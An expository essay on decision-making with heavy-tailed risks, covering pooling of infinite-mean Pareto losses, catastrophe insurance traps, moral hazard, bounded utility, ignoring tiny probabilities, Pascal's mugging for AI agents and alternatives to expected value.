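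Property insurance has a more natural upper limit, the value of the insured property. Fackler describes a model that Mack published in 1980 for large industrial fires, with an α of 0.65 or lower. The model expresses each loss as a percentage of the sum insured, from 0.01% to 100%. At α = 0.65, the mean loss is about 0.45% of the sum insured. A heavy tail is much less troubling when the insurer knows the largest possible loss.

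### Sharing only the lower part of a loss

Pooling whole infinite-mean Pareto losses makes every member worse off, so Boonen and Chiu (2026), in *Peer-to-peer risk-sharing schemes with heterogeneity and infinite-mean losses*, look for a way to pool parts of them. In their model, all losses are independent, and some members of a pool have ordinary losses with α above 1 while others have catastrophic losses with α of at most 1. If members could share only fixed percentages of each loss, the ordinary members would do best to share their losses equally among themselves and take no part of any catastrophic loss, and each catastrophic member would keep their own loss.

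Boonen and Chiu instead divide each catastrophic loss at a limit d. The part up to d goes into a common pool with the ordinary losses, and all members pay equal shares of the pool. The member with the catastrophic loss also pays the excess over d. Boonen and Chiu choose d so that the capped catastrophic loss has the same mean as an ordinary loss, which keeps the ordinary members' expected payment unchanged.

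Suppose the ordinary losses are Pareto(2), with a mean of 2, and the catastrophic ones are Pareto(0.5). If the catastrophic losses are capped at d, their mean is 2√d − 1, which equals the ordinary mean when d = 2.25. A catastrophic loss exceeds this cap with probability 1/√2.25, or two thirds, and the pool covers very little of a large loss. In a pool with three ordinary and two catastrophic members, a member with a catastrophic loss of 100 keeps 97.75 of it and expects to pay about 2.05 as its share of the pool, leaving it an expected saving of 0.2.

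The limit is this low because ordinary members swap their losses for capped catastrophic ones with no payment in either direction. If the ordinary losses were heavier, with an α of 1.1 and a mean of 11, the limit, d, would be 36, and only one catastrophic loss in six would exceed it. A pool could also offer catastrophic members a higher limit if they paid a premium.

Boonen and Chiu prove that the scheme benefits ordinary members. Their payments have the same mean as when they share only among themselves but are less spread out in the convex order, so no risk-averse ordinary member is worse off. For catastrophic members, they argue heuristically that pooling can reduce the variance of the part of the loss below d. Pooling also replaces some of that part, which is always large when the excess is large, with other members' independent losses.

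The variance argument doesn't apply to the example above. Pareto(2) losses have infinite variance, so a share of the pool is more variable than a capped loss, however many members join. If the ordinary losses are Pareto(3), their variance is finite but 36 times that of a capped Pareto(0.5) loss, so the argument works for three ordinary members only if the pool also has at least eight catastrophic members. In Boonen and Chiu's illustration, three catastrophic members are enough because the assumed ratio is 8.

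Boonen and Chiu's simulations also suggest that catastrophic members gain little. With three ordinary members at α = 2 and two catastrophic ones at α = 0.7, the scheme raises the lower quantiles of a catastrophic member's payment and reduces the higher ones, but has almost no effect near the very top. Boonen and Chiu acknowledge that a risk manager may be indifferent between sharing and not sharing because the tails are so similar, and that their heuristic arguments are not always conclusive.

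Boonen and Chiu also propose a scheme without a fixed limit. Each catastrophic loss X contributes X^(β/α) to the pool, where β is its own tail index and α is that of the ordinary losses. This contribution has the same distribution as an ordinary loss. With β = 0.5 and α = 2, a loss of 10,000 contributes 10, compared with 2.25 under the fixed limit, and membership saves its owner about 6.4 instead of 0.2. Boonen and Chiu prefer the fixed limit because it is easier to understand and better for the ordinary members. The scheme without a limit is better for catastrophic members with large losses, although a saving of 6.4 is still small compared with a loss of 10,000.

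A pool can offer much more protection if its members share a higher layer. Nguyen, Wirjanto and Yang (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling*, study pools in which each member keeps the losses below an attachment point and above a limit, a structure the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility often uses. They judge a pool by a member's total risk, which is the Value-at-Risk of the losses it keeps plus its share of the pool's Value-at-Risk. If the attachment point is at or above the member's original Value-at-Risk, pooling cannot reduce the member's total risk, because the member still bears every loss up to that level and must also contribute to the pool.

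Suppose 100 firms each have an independent Pareto(0.5) loss, with a 99% VaR of 10,000. If they share the losses in full, each firm's VaR rises to about 1 million. If they share only the part of each loss between 1,000 and 20,000, the VaR falls below 2,000, because losses within this layer are bounded and pooling them works as it does in ordinary insurance. But sharing this layer barely reduces the 99.9% VaR, which falls from 1 million to about 981,000, because each firm still has a 0.7% chance of a loss above 20,000 and must pay the excess itself.

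### Why insurers may stay out of a market they could serve

Nguyen and colleagues report that more than half of the losses from natural disasters since 2015 were uninsured. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) offers one explanation for such gaps. In its model, insurers may decline to cover catastrophes or to reinsure one another, even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. This can happen when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning that an insurer's owners cannot lose more than its capital.

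For example, suppose each insurer has capital of 50, including premiums, and can cover one independent Pareto(1) loss up to a limit of 1,000. It will do so only if its chance of running out of capital is below 1%. An insurer on its own has a 2% chance of running out. In a pool of up to 19 insurers, the chance is slightly higher, because a single loss at the limit would still ruin every member. In a pool of 100, each insurer expects to pay 7.9, and the chance that its share exceeds 50 is less than one in 40,000.

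Each of the 100 insurers would therefore offer cover if all the others did, but none would offer it alone, and neither would a group of ten. The market sells no cover even though its capital totals 5,000 and expected payments are about 790.

Limited liability makes it harder to escape the trap. An insurer on its own expects to pay only 4.9 per loss, because it stops paying when its capital of 50 is gone. Its customer bears the other 3.0 on average. In the large pool, the insurer expects to pay the full 7.9. Its owners will therefore want a higher premium to join, and customers have to be willing to pay more for reliable cover.

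*Quantitative Analysis of Extreme Risks and Extremal Dependence in Insurance and Finance* (Cui, 2019) derives how many insurers must share capped losses for pooling to reduce the Value-at-Risk (VaR). Suppose the losses are independent and non-negative, have Pareto-like tails with α below 1, and are each capped at c times the VaR. At probability levels close to 100%, sharing them among n insurers increases the VaR if n is less than c and reduces it if n is greater than c, whatever the exact value of α. The example has α = 1, just outside the theorem's range, but behaves in much the same way. Its limit of 1,000 is 20 times the 98% VaR, and pooling starts to reduce that VaR at a little over 20 insurers.

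The threshold means that higher policy limits require larger pools. If the insurers in the example offered cover up to 10,000 with the same capital, they would need more than 200 members instead of about 20. *Diversification in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Cui, Tan and Yang, 2021) finds that when losses are dependent, pooling similarly goes from harmful to preferable as the number of insurers grows. The paper concludes that insurers need to coordinate and that governments should encourage them to enter the market.

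Ibragimov and colleagues also see a possible role for a central agency that ensures risk sharing takes place. In the example, the agency would only have to get enough insurers to commit at the same time, perhaps by making every commitment conditional on a minimum number of members. It would not have to pay for any losses. The minimum matters because a pool of 15 is more dangerous for its members than no pool at all.

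The case for an agency is weaker if insurers stay out for other reasons. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) attributes market failure to many customers claiming at once, which strains an insurer's ability to pay. When customers know this, demand can rise with the price at low prices, and a failed market can be a stable equilibrium. On this account, the absence of catastrophe insurance doesn't show that losses have infinite means, and recruiting more insurers exposed to the same disaster might not help. Before setting up a pool, an agency would need to check that its members' losses are independent enough for a larger pool to reduce each member's risk.

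A government can also cover some of the upper layers. Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, show how to calculate the value of such a public backstop when private insurers have limited capacity. Without capacity limits, the best arrangement assigns each layer to whoever can bear it at the lowest cost. When that participant runs out of capacity, others have to take over, and the value of extra public capacity depends on what they would charge. In the paper's example of a reinsurance programme, this value drops sharply at certain points as the backstop grows.

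Their method applies only to bounded losses, so the government still has to set an upper limit for the programme. With Pareto(0.5) losses, that limit largely determines the cost. Raising it from 1 billion to 10 billion would add about 137,000 to the government's expected payment per loss, more than twice the expected payment for the whole layer from 1 million to 1 billion.

### How caps weaken the incentive to prevent losses

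People and firms tend to take less care when others bear the cost, which economists call moral hazard. Limited liability creates it even without insurance. Suppose the firm choosing a site for its plant has capital of 100 million, and no accident can cost more than 1 trillion. At the southern site, which has the heavier tail, an accident costs the firm 19 million on average, out of an expected total of about 2 billion. The firm therefore has no financial reason to spend more than 19 million on preventing it. At the northern site, the firm bears 5.6 million of an expected 14.8 million. The share of the expected loss that falls on others grows as the tail gets heavier.

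Limited liability can also lead the firm to choose the more dangerous site. Suppose it has only 10 million in capital and is choosing between the northern plant and the small southern one. Its capital caps its loss at 10 million, which gives the small southern plant the lower expected cost, so the firm builds there. But with the same bound of 1 trillion, an accident there costs everyone combined 632 million on average, far more than an accident in the north. A law that capped the firm's liability at 10 million would have the same effect on a much richer firm.

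Compulsory insurance can correct this choice if the premium depends on the site and the limit is above about 72 million, the cap at which the ranking of the two plants changes. The northern plant is then cheaper to insure. With a lower limit, the requirement reinforces the wrong choice, and the insurer has little reason to look for hazards that matter only above its limit, since it would not pay for the additional damage.

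If the insurer cannot tell the sites apart and charges the same premium for both, the firm has no financial reason to prefer the safer one. Insurers often respond to moral hazard by adding a deductible, so that the policyholder bears part of every loss. Here a deductible of 10 million would backfire, because the firm would pay the first 10 million of any accident and the small southern plant would again cost it less. A deductible encourages firms to avoid frequent moderate losses, and when tails are this heavy, avoiding those losses can mean accepting a much greater risk of an enormous one.

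Leaving the loss above the cap with the firm gives it a reason to prevent the worst accidents, but only if it has the money to pay for them. Boonen and Chiu's scheme provides this incentive because each catastrophic member bears the full excess over d. But if a member's capital is not much greater than d, most of the excess falls on its creditors and the accident's victims, who had no say in how much care the member took.

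## Bounded utility and ignoring tiny probabilities

Truncation changes which losses can happen, and a policy limit changes who pays for them. An agent can also leave the world and the contract alone and change how it evaluates outcomes. Bounded utility puts a ceiling on the value of any outcome, however large. Small-probability neglect treats outcomes below a chosen probability as if they could not happen. (The agents here are individuals, firms and AI systems. Most outcomes are gains, and losses come in where they lead to a different answer.)

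Bounding utility and ignoring tiny probabilities give nearly the same value for the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n). Suppose an agent values every dollar equally up to 2^20 dollars, about 1.05 million, and additional dollars not at all. The first 20 prizes each add 1 dollar to the expected value. All later prizes count as 2^20 dollars and have a combined probability of 2^(−20), so together they add 1 more, for a total of 21 dollars. If the agent instead ignores every prize with a probability below 2^(−20), about one in a million, only the first 20 prizes remain and the lottery is worth 20 dollars.

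The two remedies can also be far apart:

| Gamble | Value with a ceiling of 2^20 dollars | Value ignoring chances below 2^(−20) |
|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg lottery | $21 | $20 |
| 10% chance of $1 billion | about $105,000 | $100 million |
| One in 2 million chance of $1 million | $0.50 | $0 |

With the ceiling, the agent would take a sure 200,000 dollars over the 10% chance of a billion, and would pay 40 cents for the ticket in the last row. An agent that ignores small chances would take the 10% chance of a billion and would not pay 40 cents for the ticket.

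### Bernoulli's logarithm and Menger's reply

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money is its logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. The expected utility of the St. Petersburg lottery is then the sum of n·ln 2/2^n over all n ≥ 1, which equals 2 ln 2 = ln 4. To an agent with no other money, the lottery is worth exactly 4 dollars.

The logarithm has no upper limit, though, so expected utility can still be infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. If the lottery pays 2^(2^n) dollars, the prizes are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion. Their utilities, in base-2 logarithms, are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so every term again adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. The lottery pays 65,536 dollars or less fifteen times in sixteen, yet an agent with Bernoulli's utility would give up any fortune for a ticket. Chen and Wang add that it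 would do the same for a tiny fraction of a ticket.

The same construction gives an infinite expected utility under any utility function without a ceiling, because for every n there is a prize with a utility of at least 2^n that the lottery can award with probability 2^(−n). *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this point back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. If utility has a ceiling, no such prizes exist for large n, and the expected utility of a lottery can never exceed the ceiling.

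### The axiomatic case for a ceiling

The axioms of rational preference used to justify maximizing expected utility also support a ceiling on utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists the usual four: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble that gives X with a small enough positive probability, and Z otherwise, is worse than Y. Let X be a lottery with infinite expected utility, Y a sure 100 dollars and Z nothing. Any positive chance of X also has infinite expected utility, so no such gamble is worse than 100 dollars, and continuity fails.

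The argument depends on applying the axioms to lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. Someone who restricts the axioms to finite lotteries can keep an unbounded utility function, but then has no ranking for a Pareto loss.

An agent with unbounded utility can also pay for something it could have had for free. Kosonen describes an agent that holds a ticket paying one dollar more than the St. Petersburg lottery. Once the agent knows what it has won, a dealer will offer a new St. Petersburg ticket in exchange for those winnings plus 100 dollars. The agent will accept, because the new ticket has infinite expected value and the winnings are finite. The agent foresees this trade, so it prefers to pay 50 dollars now to receive no further offers. It could have kept its original ticket for free by refusing the trade.

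The economist Robert Aumann argued more directly for a ceiling on utility. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes his argument as follows. If utility were unbounded, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would be good enough for an agent to give up a long and happy life for that chance. The paper replies that this rules out unbounded utilities but not infinite ones, since a long and happy life could itself have infinite utility that nothing exceeds. An agent with such a utility would refuse Aumann's trade, but it would also refuse to risk its life at all for any finite benefit, which is a serious drawback.

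### Unbounded utility with a universal prior

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that for some idealized agents every option already contains a gamble like the St. Petersburg lottery, so the trouble arises even if no one offers the lottery itself.

The agent does not know how its environment turns inputs into outputs. It considers every computable rule that fits its data possible and gives each one a probability above some positive lower bound that a program could calculate. Theoretical designs such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal general-purpose agent, assign probabilities this way. De Blanc proved that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

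The proof compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast payoffs rise. If we number all possible programs and write B(n) for the largest output among the first n, then B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. Each of these programs can be converted into an environment that fits the agent's data and has a utility at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The lower bound on the environments' probabilities shrinks only at a computable rate, so the absolute value of the utility exceeds 1 divided by the probability infinitely often. The sum for expected utility then has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge.

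Short programs with enormous outputs show why this happens. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. A program that outputs 9^9, about 387 million, needs roughly two more characters to output 9^(9^9), which has about 370 million digits. Those two characters add 16 bits, which divide the probability by only 65,536.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and compares whole policies. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Experience does not fix this, because an environment that matches all the data is at least as probable after the agent sees the data as it was before.

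The 2009 paper offers four ways to avoid the problem. Utility could depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, it could be uncomputable, it could be bounded, or the agent could consider fewer environments. De Blanc considers bounding utility the simplest. He also calls the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions perhaps the paper's most questionable, comparing it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves.

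No real AI system calculates with a universal prior, so the theorem doesn't show that existing agents have undefined expected utilities. An agent that considers a finite list of possibilities always gets a finite answer. But if its utility is unbounded, the answer may depend mostly on which far-fetched possibilities the list includes.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses a bound for a similar technical purpose in its model of programs that design their successors. If average utility is a bounded and continuous function of fitness, the programs' expected utility converges as their fitness converges to its maximum. Without those conditions, even a small chance of one catastrophic program could drive expected utility to minus infinity, though bounding utility does not make such a program less likely.

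### Objections to a ceiling

An agent whose utility is near its ceiling is almost indifferent to further improvement. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring an agent extremely close to the ceiling, and compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent prefers the first, because the extra second of misery matters more to it than the extra happy years.

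A floor on utility makes an agent seek risk where it should be most careful. Suppose an agent regards all losses of 10 million or more as equally bad. It would rather take a 99% chance of losing 10 trillion than lose 10 million for certain, because the gamble offers a 1% chance of losing nothing. Limited liability gave the firm with 10 million in capital the same incentive when it chose the small southern plant, but this agent's incentive comes from its own values, so no rule about who pays can correct it.

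A ceiling also makes the value of an action depend on unrelated facts. If the agent cares about the total welfare in the universe, and distant galaxies already contain enough happy lives to bring its utility near the ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty counts for almost nothing. Total utilitarianism measures the goodness of a population by its total well-being. Kosonen proves that an agent that combines this view with bounded utility will sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

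The height of the ceiling is also hard to justify. It hardly matters for the St. Petersburg lottery, where raising the ceiling from 2^20 to 2^40 dollars (about a trillion) increases the value only from 21 to 41 dollars. But for a Pareto(0.5) gain, raising it from a million to a trillion dollars multiplies the value by about a thousand. A very high ceiling has little effect on ordinary decisions, which answers most of the examples above in practice, but it also makes it easier for tiny chances of enormous prizes to dominate.

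### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the original St. Petersburg problem, suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. More recently, Bradley Monton has defended the view that a rational agent must do so, while Nicholas Smith holds that it may. In the simplest version, the agent discards every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, scales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and maximizes expected utility as usual.

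Kosonen reports two historical thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The Comte de Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. The Marquis de Condorcet, on similar grounds, chose one in 144,768. The St. Petersburg lottery is worth about 13 dollars with Buffon's threshold and 17 with Condorcet's. But the rule doesn't limit the size of the prizes that remain. If an agent that values every dollar equally ignores chances below 2^(−20), it still values the lottery with prizes of 2^(2^n) at a sum with more than 300,000 digits.

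Whether an agent ignores a possibility depends on what counts as a single outcome. Beckstead and Thomas consider a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, and an agent that listed them separately would ignore them all. A Pareto loss has the same problem, because the probability of any exact amount is zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises a similar objection to ignoring unlikely states of the world. An agent that ignores a state also becomes indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome in that state and a far worse one.

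Dividing outcomes finely can even lead the agent to choose a dominated option, one that is never better and sometimes far worse. Suppose ticket A pays 10 dollars if a coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails. Ticket B pays 10 dollars on heads and, on tails, a random amount between 1,000 and 11,000 dollars, with a million equally likely values. Each value has a probability of one in 2 million, so an agent that ignores outcomes with probabilities below one in a million discards them all and values B at 10 dollars. It values A at 15 dollars, so it chooses A.

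Beckstead and Thomas repair both faults with a rule they call tail discounting, though they do not endorse it. The agent considers the probability of getting a given payoff or better, and of getting that payoff or worse, instead of the probability of that exact payoff. If either probability is below the threshold, the payoff counts as extreme and the agent uses it only to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, only the highest payoff of ticket B is extreme, and the agent correctly prefers B to A. For a Pareto loss, the rule discards amounts above a very high Value-at-Risk. An agent following the rule prefers the northern plant to the small southern one at every threshold below about 2.7%, which is far above the thresholds that Buffon and Condorcet chose.

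Oddly, the repaired rule treats creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold as no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of deciding which outcomes to ignore either gives tiny chances of huge prizes as much weight as ordinary expected utility does, or makes the agent's preferences cyclic. This holds even if the threshold varies with the context.

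Ignoring tiny probabilities can cause trouble over a sequence of choices, because small risks add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of a driver who ignores risks below one in a billion. Wearing a seatbelt for a single mile reduces the chance of death by less than that, so the driver decides at the start of each mile not to wear one, and drives 500 miles without it. The essay's reply is that an agent should judge a whole policy by its total risk, and it puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100.

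This reply works for seatbelts, but someone must decide which risks to add together, and the agent's choice depends on that decision. Suppose an AI system handles 10 million tasks a year and each has a one in 2 million chance of causing a loss of 1 million dollars. If the system judges each task separately and ignores probabilities below one in a million, it ignores all of these risks, yet the operator should expect five such losses a year. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023) makes a similar point about safety engineering, where a single inspection barely changes the chance of disaster, but people still praise careful inspectors.

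A dealer can also exploit an agent that follows the rule. Kosonen thinks the most serious form of this problem is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off for certain. It works because ignoring small probabilities violates independence, the axiom that if an agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y.

For example, suppose an agent that ignores chances below one in a million holds a ticket that pays 1,000 dollars if two coins both land heads. If they do, a dealer will offer the agent a one in 500,000 chance of a billion dollars in exchange for the 1,000 dollars and another 100. At that point the chance is above the threshold and worth 2,000 dollars, so the agent will accept. Before the coins land, however, its overall chance of winning the billion is one in 2 million, which it ignores. It therefore counts only the trade's downside,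 which is losing a ticket worth 250 dollars and having a one in four chance of paying another 100. So it will pay the dealer 50 dollars now to withdraw the offer, even though it could refuse the offer later for free.

Foresight leads this agent to pay, so it offers no protection. The agent could instead resolve at the start to refuse the trade and keep to that plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this defence, arguing that its problems become clear once it is spelled out in detail, and Kosonen still finds the money pump a difficult challenge after considering several such replies. A designer could force an AI agent to follow its earlier plan, but the agent would then have to refuse trades that its own rule recommends when they are offered. An agent that maximizes a bounded expected utility satisfies independence and avoids the problem.

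### Timidity, recklessness or intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulties are not limited to these two remedies. In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

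The general argument has two premises. The first is that the agent is not timid. An agent is timid if, for some payoff, no increase in its size would make up for even the slightest fall in its probability. The second is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

By the first premise, a large enough increase in a payoff makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Starting from any sure payoff, a finite number of these steps can reduce the probability to any positive level. If each step cuts it by 0.1%, 13,809 steps take it below one in a million. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first. The agent is therefore reckless, meaning that it would give up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of some finite but much larger one. To avoid recklessness, it has to reject one of the two premises.

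Bounded utility and small-probability neglect both reject the first premise, but after very different numbers of trades. An agent that sees no value in years beyond the first million accepts six of the devil's trades and refuses the seventh, keeping a 99.4% chance of a million years. An agent that ignores chances below one in a million accepts 13,808 trades before it refuses one. By then it is almost as sure to die that night as a reckless agent, so neglect provides little protection here, even though it is timid in theory.

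Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity without relying on the devil's trades. Their argument starts with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes the plan save ten times as many lives in 99% of the cases where it works, but only 999 in the other 1%. That seems clearly better. After 1,000 such changes, each taking one more life from the same 1% of cases, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent that prefers the original plan must reject at least one of the changes, although each one risks a single life for a much likelier and vastly greater benefit.

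Recklessness has its own drawback. A reckless agent would prefer a 1/2 chance of some payoff x₁ to a modest sure payoff, a 1/4 chance of some x₂ to x₁ for certain, a 1/8 chance of some x₃ to x₂ for certain, and so on. The agent would therefore prefer a lottery that gives each payoff xₙ with probability 1/2^n to any payoff the lottery could give. If it held two independent tickets for this lottery, it would trade whatever the first one won for the second, before the second was drawn, even though the tickets are equally good.

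Beckstead and Thomas do not choose between the three options. They see their arguments as some support for rejecting transitivity, although they are not inclined to reject it. They also show that uncertainty about ethics favours recklessness. If an agent maximizes a weighted sum of the utilities that several moral theories assign, and one of those utilities has no upper limit, then the sum has no upper limit either.

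*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to their paper, argues that people can set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history. That is reasonable advice for a person, but a software agent needs a procedure for recognizing such cases and a different way to decide them. Another possibility is to keep value unbounded and rank options without calculating their expected values.

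### Pascal's mugging and a cut-off for AI agents

Pascal's mugging shows how someone could exploit a reckless agent. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, which draws on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in return. The agent thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if it gives the promise a fixed positive probability p, and paying lowers its utility by c, then paying is the better choice whenever the promised reward is worth more than c/p, so the stranger can get the money just by promising enough.

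One reply is that larger promises are less credible, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more if the probability p falls faster than the promised reward grows. This reply is reasonable for most offers, but de Blanc's theorem implies that an agent with a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility cannot rely on it in general. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes the mugging from the St. Petersburg lottery, in which the agent knows the chance of every prize. The probability that a mugger is honest is only a guess, so the agent has more reason to disregard that probability.

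A ceiling limits what the mugger can promise but does not always prevent the mugging. With a ceiling of 2^20 dollars, an agent would still hand over 5 dollars if it thought the chance of receiving the maximum exceeded about one in 210,000. The agent also needs a floor on losses, because the mugger could threaten it instead.

In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that AI agents ignore any outcome with a probability below a threshold ε. Razdan considers bounded utility a useful extra safeguard but objects to requiring it, partly because an agent could rationally value some goods without limit. To avoid an arbitrary threshold, Razdan would set ε at least as high as the chance that the agent's reasoning or perception has failed catastrophically. Engineers could estimate this chance from failure rates, and Razdan suggests it might be 10^(−10) or less in a well-designed system.

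The justification is that the agent can never have good evidence for a hypothesis less likely than its own malfunction, because a malfunction would always explain the evidence better. This holds only when a malfunction, or a deceiver, would be about as likely to produce the evidence as the hypothesis would. Any particular sequence of 40 coin flips has a probability of about 10^(−12), but an agent that watches the flips should believe what it sees, because a malfunction could have made it report any of about a trillion sequences and would be unlikely to produce that particular one.

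The threshold may also be too low to stop a mugging. If an agent with unbounded utility gives a stranger's promise a probability of one in a billion, the promise passes a cut-off of 10^(−10), and the stranger can raise the promised reward until the agent accepts. Razdan allows designers to set ε higher for safety, but with a cut-off of one in a million, the agent would ignore the repeated risk in the example of 10 million tasks. Some object that the agent might overlook grave dangers. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than a realistic ε, and that separate safety analyses can handle the rest with other thresholds. Those analyses would have to catch every serious risk that the agent discards.

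*Bounding the Long Tail* appeared as a preprint in January 2026, and IEEE has since published a version. It contains no experiments and leaves simulations with deceptive opponents to future work. Those simulations should include muggers who learn where the cut-off is and make their promises just credible enough to pass it. They should also include ordinary hazards whose probability is negligible in one task but adds up over 10 million tasks.

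## Ranking options without their expected values

Instead of changing a gamble so that its expected value is finite, an agent can leave every outcome and probability as it is and compare options in some other way. This ranks many pairs that expected value cannot, but each method either leaves some pairs unranked or gives up a property that people normally want from a price. (Under the next heading, outcomes are losses to a firm. After that they are mostly gains to an individual, with some returns to the firm's plant sites.)

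### Quantiles as decision rules

A firm that picks the option with the lowest VaR can always compare its options, because VaR is finite for every loss. Suppose it uses the 99% VaR to compare two contracts, with losses in millions. Contract A has a Pareto(1) loss. Contract B has the same loss distribution up to 100, but above that the probability that its loss exceeds x is 0.01 · (100/x)^(1/4).

| Measure | Contract A | Contract B |
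|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of losing more than 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Average VaR from 99% to 99.9% | 256 | 37,000 |
| 99% Expected Shortfall | infinite | infinite |

The rule ranks the contracts equally, although B is a thousand times as likely to cost more than 1 trillion. Anyone judged by VaR can exploit this. For example, a trader could accept a premium of 1 million for a promise to pay 10 billion if an event with a probability of 0.9% occurs. The 99% VaR of that position is minus 1 million, the same as for a sure gain of 1 million, and it would not change if the promised payment were 10 trillion.

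The third row of the table is Range Value-at-Risk, or Range-VaR, which averages the VaR between two levels. Chen and Wang list it among the measures that remain useful when the mean is infinite. It correctly ranks contract A as better, whereas Expected Shortfall cannot distinguish between the two contracts. But Range-VaR ignores the worst 0.1% of cases, so the trader can evade it by finding a rarer event. Neither VaR nor Range-VaR ever ranks a stochastically larger loss as better than a smaller one, but both can rank them as equal.

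### Comparing options by their differences

In 2008 Mark Colyvan, who devised the Petrograd game, proposed relative expectation theory. The agent calculates the expected value of the difference between two options, instead of subtracting one expected value from the other. The Petrograd game adds one dollar to every prize in the St. Petersburg lottery, so it beats the lottery by one dollar.

Comparing payoffs state by state has a drawback. If an agent must choose between two independent St. Petersburg tickets, the difference between their payoffs has an undefined mean, so the theory cannot conclude that the tickets are equally good. A stronger version, which Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, traces to Colyvan and Hájek and to Christopher Meacham, matches payoffs by rank instead. It compares the worst outcomes of one option with the worst of the other, the median with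 the median, and so on. If v_A(p) is the p-quantile of option A, the relative expectation is

RE(A, B) = ∫₀¹ (v_A(p) − v_B(p)) dp,

and A is better if this is positive. The two independent tickets have the same quantiles, so they now tie.

Chen and Wang propose almost the same formula for losses. They adapt the overtaking criterion, which economists use to compare plans whose total value is infinite. An agent that assigns badness b(x) to a loss of x prefers loss X to loss Y if

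∫₀¹ (b(VaR_p(X)) − b(VaR_p(Y))) dp < 0.

If every extra dollar of loss is equally bad, this is the relative expectation applied to losses. If larger losses are disproportionately bad, both expected utilities may be minus infinity, but the integral of the differences can still show which loss is worse.

Adding 1 to every outcome of a Cauchy gamble raises every quantile by exactly 1, so the relative expectation of the new gamble over the original is 1. Both rules favour the new gamble if outcomes are gains, and the original if they are losses.

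The rules can also rank some options when neither dominates the other. In the worst fraction q of cases, the northern plant costs at least 1/q million and the small southern plant at least 0.1/q² million. The southern plant is cheaper except in the worst 10% of cases, where its extra cost adds up to infinity, so both rules rank the northern plant higher. The firm should accept that ranking only if it trusts the Pareto curves far beyond its data, because the southern plant has the lower expected cost if costs are capped anywhere below about 72 million.

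Neither rule can compare a Cauchy gamble with a sure payment of zero, because the difference between them is the gamble itself, whose mean is undefined. Subtracting a constant leaves the mean undefined, so the rules cannot even rank the gamble above a sure loss of a billion.

### The Pasadena game and weak expectations

The Pasadena game has the same problem. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, on flip n. The player wins 2^n/n dollars if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even, so the first four payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3 and −4. Weighted by their probabilities, the payoffs form the series

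1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69, in this order but can produce any total at all in others. The coin produces only one of these payoffs, so the game itself gives no reason to add them in a particular order. Relative expectation theory ranks the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more in every case, above the Pasadena game, but it cannot compare either with not playing.

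In 2008 Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing a game by its weak expectation, the number that the average payoff is very likely to be close to after enough independent plays. For the Pasadena game it is ln 2, or about 69 cents. An agent that paid 60 cents a game would very probably finish ahead after enough games, and one that paid 80 cents would very probably finish behind. The expectation is only "weak" because rare, huge payoffs keep the average from settling down in a single unending run.

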